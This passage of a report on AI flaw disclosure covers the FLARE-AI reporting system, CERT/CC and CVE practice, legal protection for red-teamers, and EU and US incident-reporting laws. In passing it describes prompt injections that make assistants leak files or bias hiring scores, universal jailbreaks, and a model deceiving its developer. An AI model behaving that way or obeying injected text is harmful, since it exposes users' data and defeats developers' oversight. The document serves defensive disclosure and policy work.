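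Five companies paid the team a total of $11,232 in bounties, but companies typically pay nothing for flaws reported through CERT/CC. Researchers who want to be paid therefore do better by reporting separately to companies with bounties, which leaves everyone else uninformed. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) calls this mismatch potentially dangerous. Boucher recommends that bounty programmes also pay for reports made through a shared channel.

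### The 2025 proposal for a coordination centre

In 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, called for extending disclosure beyond security, and participants at that year's DEF CON event tried this on OLMo. In 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and social science proposed a system for reporting AI flaws that would not depend on one researcher's persistence.

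As Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal, researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, gives the time of the failure, explains how to reproduce it and names any policy it broke. Developers would publish rules for good-faith research and offer safe harbor to people who followed them. They would also provide a reporting channel that, unlike an ordinary company email address, lets a researcher remain anonymous and still follow the repair.

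A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who might need to act. These recipients could include the supplier of the training data, the model's developer, websites that host copies of the model, companies that build products on it, and government agencies. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

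Telling more companies about an unrepaired flaw also makes a leak more likely. Longpre and Appel accept that early reporting can be riskier when several systems share a flaw. Gray Swan withheld most of its contest attacks from the public for a similar reason. A centre could reduce the risk by telling only those who can make repairs, but it would need to know which models each company had built on, and many companies do not disclose this.

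### What twelve reporting systems ask for

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is the working successor to the proposal. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems before designing it. The table below lists five of them alongside FLARE-AI. MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems, and the AI Incident Database collects harms that have reached the news.

| System | Products covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
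|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's disclosure form | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine offered a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The researchers counted policies and processes, not reports actually shared, so the last figure doesn't show how many systems coordinated in practice. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although the people who receive reports said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent.

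Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI companies and 14 academics. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. They warned that a long form would put people off, while the companies wanted enough detail to reproduce a failure. The final form has six required fields and shows optional ones only when relevant.

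Some of the changes addressed researchers' legal worries. The team renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations", because the original name sounded as if the person reporting was admitting to one, and made contact details optional. The consultation was limited, since most of the organisations were North American or European.

### How FLARE-AI routes a report

Someone who found a weakness in several AI browsers would use FLARE-AI as follows:

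1. They answer three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system refuses the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities.
2. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, such as a vulnerability or a security incident, and determine which further questions appear.
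3. The software produces a standard file that other organisations' systems can read. It suggests recipients based on the products named and the kind of flaw.
4. The person chooses who should receive the report, or downloads it and sends it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep a copy.

A shared reporting system could save researchers a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms.

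However, the suggestions are only as complete as the researcher's list of affected products. The paper's sample report, which describes the 2023 attack that recovered part of OpenAI's models, names only OpenAI's products, although Google's interface had the same weakness. The report is only an illustration, but a real reporter could easily make the same omission. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, an adviser to the project, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find a problem in one model do not usually check every other vendor. The institute has connected FLARE-AI to VINCE so that CERT/CC's staff can look for other affected products and contact their makers.

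Easier reporting could also add to the flood of invalid automated reports that led Google to restrict its open-source bounty. A shared reporting tool could send each invalid report to a dozen recipients at once. Security researchers in the consultation expected large numbers of near-identical reports and suggested that the software compare reports by meaning, since exact matching would miss duplicates with slightly different wording.

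There is no public evidence yet that FLARE-AI has led to a repair. It launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and Zhu and colleagues gave no figures for its use. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the system increases reporting or speeds up triage. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as an early project that depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

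They want a clearing house with more responsibility, which would grade each jailbreak by a published standard, notify all affected companies and relevant governments at once, and later publish how long each company took to fix it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and says even his organisation cannot be sure that companies will act on its findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement to share such information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The two authors ask the forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement.

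### What CERT/CC has learned

CERT/CC has coordinated software vulnerabilities since 1988, and its parent institute formed a team for AI security incidents in 2023, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Some of its lessons about AI systems also apply to other new technologies. *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, a CERT/CC guide that grew out of earlier work on internet-connected devices, describes new vendors going through something like the stages of grief when a stranger reports a flaw. CERT/CC staff often have to repeat arguments about disclosure that the software industry had decades ago.

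Other difficulties are more specific to machine learning. A company that builds on someone else's model often cannot examine it with ordinary code-checking tools, and may have to wait for the supplier before updating it. CERT/CC also reports that people in AI disagree about what "fixing" a vulnerability means.

In April 2025 CERT/CC published Vulnerability Note VU#667211, about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The note described each jailbreak as minor in itself but the shared weakness as a concern. A report to one vendor would not have produced this kind of warning. Readers could do little with it, though, because users of a hosted chatbot cannot install a patch.

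### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

The CVE Program's rules count a weakness in a product as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means reading something secret, altering something without permission or stopping something from working. The rules also forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from refusing one solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud.

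By this test, an injected email that makes an assistant leak private files clearly qualifies, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak, an attack of this kind, a CVE number. A chatbot that invents a law does not qualify, because nobody has attacked it. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because getting a model to write forbidden instructions breaks its developer's policy but usually exposes no one's data and alters no one's system. Longpre and colleagues write that the catalogue contains only two entries related to machine learning. They must be using a very narrow definition, since Microsoft alone has received several entries for Copilot.

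Who decides whether to issue a number matters almost as much as the definition. A vendor authorised to issue numbers for its own products normally makes the first decision, which helps explain why the thefts of secret keys through three companies' coding agents received none. A researcher can dispute the decision or, where no other organisation covers the product, ask MITRE, which runs the catalogue. None of the companies that Boucher's team told about Trojan Source would issue a number, so the team asked MITRE, which issued two the same day.

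Boucher writes that MITRE did not appear to judge whether the problem was a vulnerability. The CVE numbers still made vendors pay more attention, in line with what Spring and colleagues had hoped. CERT/CC can also issue CVE numbers for flaws reported through FLARE-AI, which gives researchers another route when several companies share a flaw and none wants to be associated with it.

### Legal risk for researchers

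A researcher who tests a chatbot for dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use. In the United States, two federal laws could also apply. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is less clear whether it covers testing a model for bias or harmful advice.

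The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions, and one already protects good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another that would cover tests of generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Office recommended against it that October. It concluded that an exemption would not help because the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to close accounts. The decision left researchers dependent on the companies' permission, although it did not make AI red teaming illegal.

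Company safe harbors give researchers permission to test, but often only for security research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these safe harbors may not cover jailbreaks, which many companies exclude from their security programmes. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, back stronger legal protection for independent researchers. In January 2026 HackerOne released its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over such testing, and waives terms of use that would forbid it.

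The framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who wants to know whether one jailbreak works on eight companies' models therefore needs a promise from each company, and a single refusal could deter them from checking. Companies also cannot waive the criminal law on child sexual abuse material. Keeping such output, even as evidence of a flaw, may be a crime, but only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave people reporting flaws guidance about this.

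Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a developer may prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak because a written record could help someone prove negligence later. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Liability concerns may not have been the reason, since a small or disorganised safety team might also have failed to respond.

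### Duties to report exploited vulnerabilities

Until recently, companies could mostly decide whether to tell a government about a flaw in an AI product. The European Union and two US states have now passed laws that require some reports. Each required report covers either an exploited weakness or a harmful event.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerabilities | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours | Since 11 September 2026 |
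| EU AI Act: incidents with the most powerful models | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: incidents with high-risk systems | Suppliers of AI for uses such as recruitment or medical devices | Usually 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53: critical safety incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
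| New York's RAISE Act: critical safety incidents | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest to ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Article 14 requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their product once they have reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited it. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how users can protect themselves.

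A prompt injection could trigger this duty if criminals used it to steal data through a product such as Cursor, which customers install on their computers. A service that people use only through a website is generally outside the Act, although a company's servers can count as part of an installed product that depends on them. A jailbreak by the product's user would be harder to fit into the definition, which requires an attacker to act without the system owner's permission.

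Article 14 would not require vendors to report most of the flaws that researchers have disclosed in AI products. The Act's preamble excludes vulnerabilities that people find through good-faith testing, and the duty to report begins only when there is evidence of an attack. There were no known attacks using EchoLeak or ReLeak, for example. A vendor that keeps poor logs may also have less to report, because it is less likely to find evidence of an attack.

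The reporting duty sets no deadline for a repair. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, however long that takes. From 11 December 2027, when the rest of the Act begins to apply, manufacturers will have to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk, and publish information about those they have fixed. A vendor that quietly patched a flaw in a coding assistant sold in the EU, as Anthropic did with one in Claude Code's sandbox, would then generally have to tell its users about it.

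The Act will also require products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this applicable. It is unclear how regulators will apply this requirement to prompt injection, which all makers of AI agents know about but cannot eliminate. Regulators could accept strict limits on what a hijacked agent can do as an adequate remedy, but a literal reading would keep many agents off the market.

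### Duties to report incidents

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have this duty, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines, such as five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

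For high-risk systems, the duty in effect does not apply until other parts of the Act do. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the AI Act, a prompt injection could trigger a report if its consequences were bad enough, because the cause of an incident does not matter. David C's recruitment system would count as high-risk. A candidate who used a hidden line to raise their own score would probably not cause a serious incident, but an injection that made the system reject applicants because of their ethnicity might. After reporting an incident, the supplier of a high-risk system must investigate and take corrective action. The Act also requires these systems to resist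 outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Developers of general-purpose models must reduce systemic risks and include possible corrective measures in their reports, but they still have considerable choice about what to change.

California's SB 53 addresses much rarer events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or an autonomous cyberattack. Developers must report harm from such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test.

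A prompt injection could be reportable if, for instance, it caused an agent to attack a power grid and enough people were injured. The theft of one company's emails would fall far short of the reporting threshold. Discovering a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons would not by itself be reportable, even though the jailbreak might deserve more urgent attention than many incidents. SB 53 does not require a developer to fix the flaw behind an incident, though large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish.

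New York's RAISE Act adopts much of California's approach but gives developers less time to report. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Like SB 53, it requires a published safety framework and does not set a deadline for fixing a flaw.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, is more likely to apply to an ordinary leak from an AI assistant. It requires an organisation that controls personal data to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If an attacker used prompt injection to steal a customer list from an assistant, the business using the assistant would normally have to make the report, and its AI supplier would have to tell the business about the breach. The regulator would be concerned mainly with the people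 on the list rather than how the model failed.

### Who else learns of the flaw

Reports to governments will not automatically reach other AI companies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national response teams pass reports to their counterparts in other affected EU countries. California keeps reports of critical safety incidents out of its public records system, and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. FLARE-AI does not solve this problem, since it does not prepare reports in the form that particular regulators require.

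From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If regulators treat a language model as a component, a company that found a flaw in the model behind its coding assistant would have to tell the model's developer. The flaw could affect every other product built on the model, but this rule would not require the developer to warn the makers of those products.
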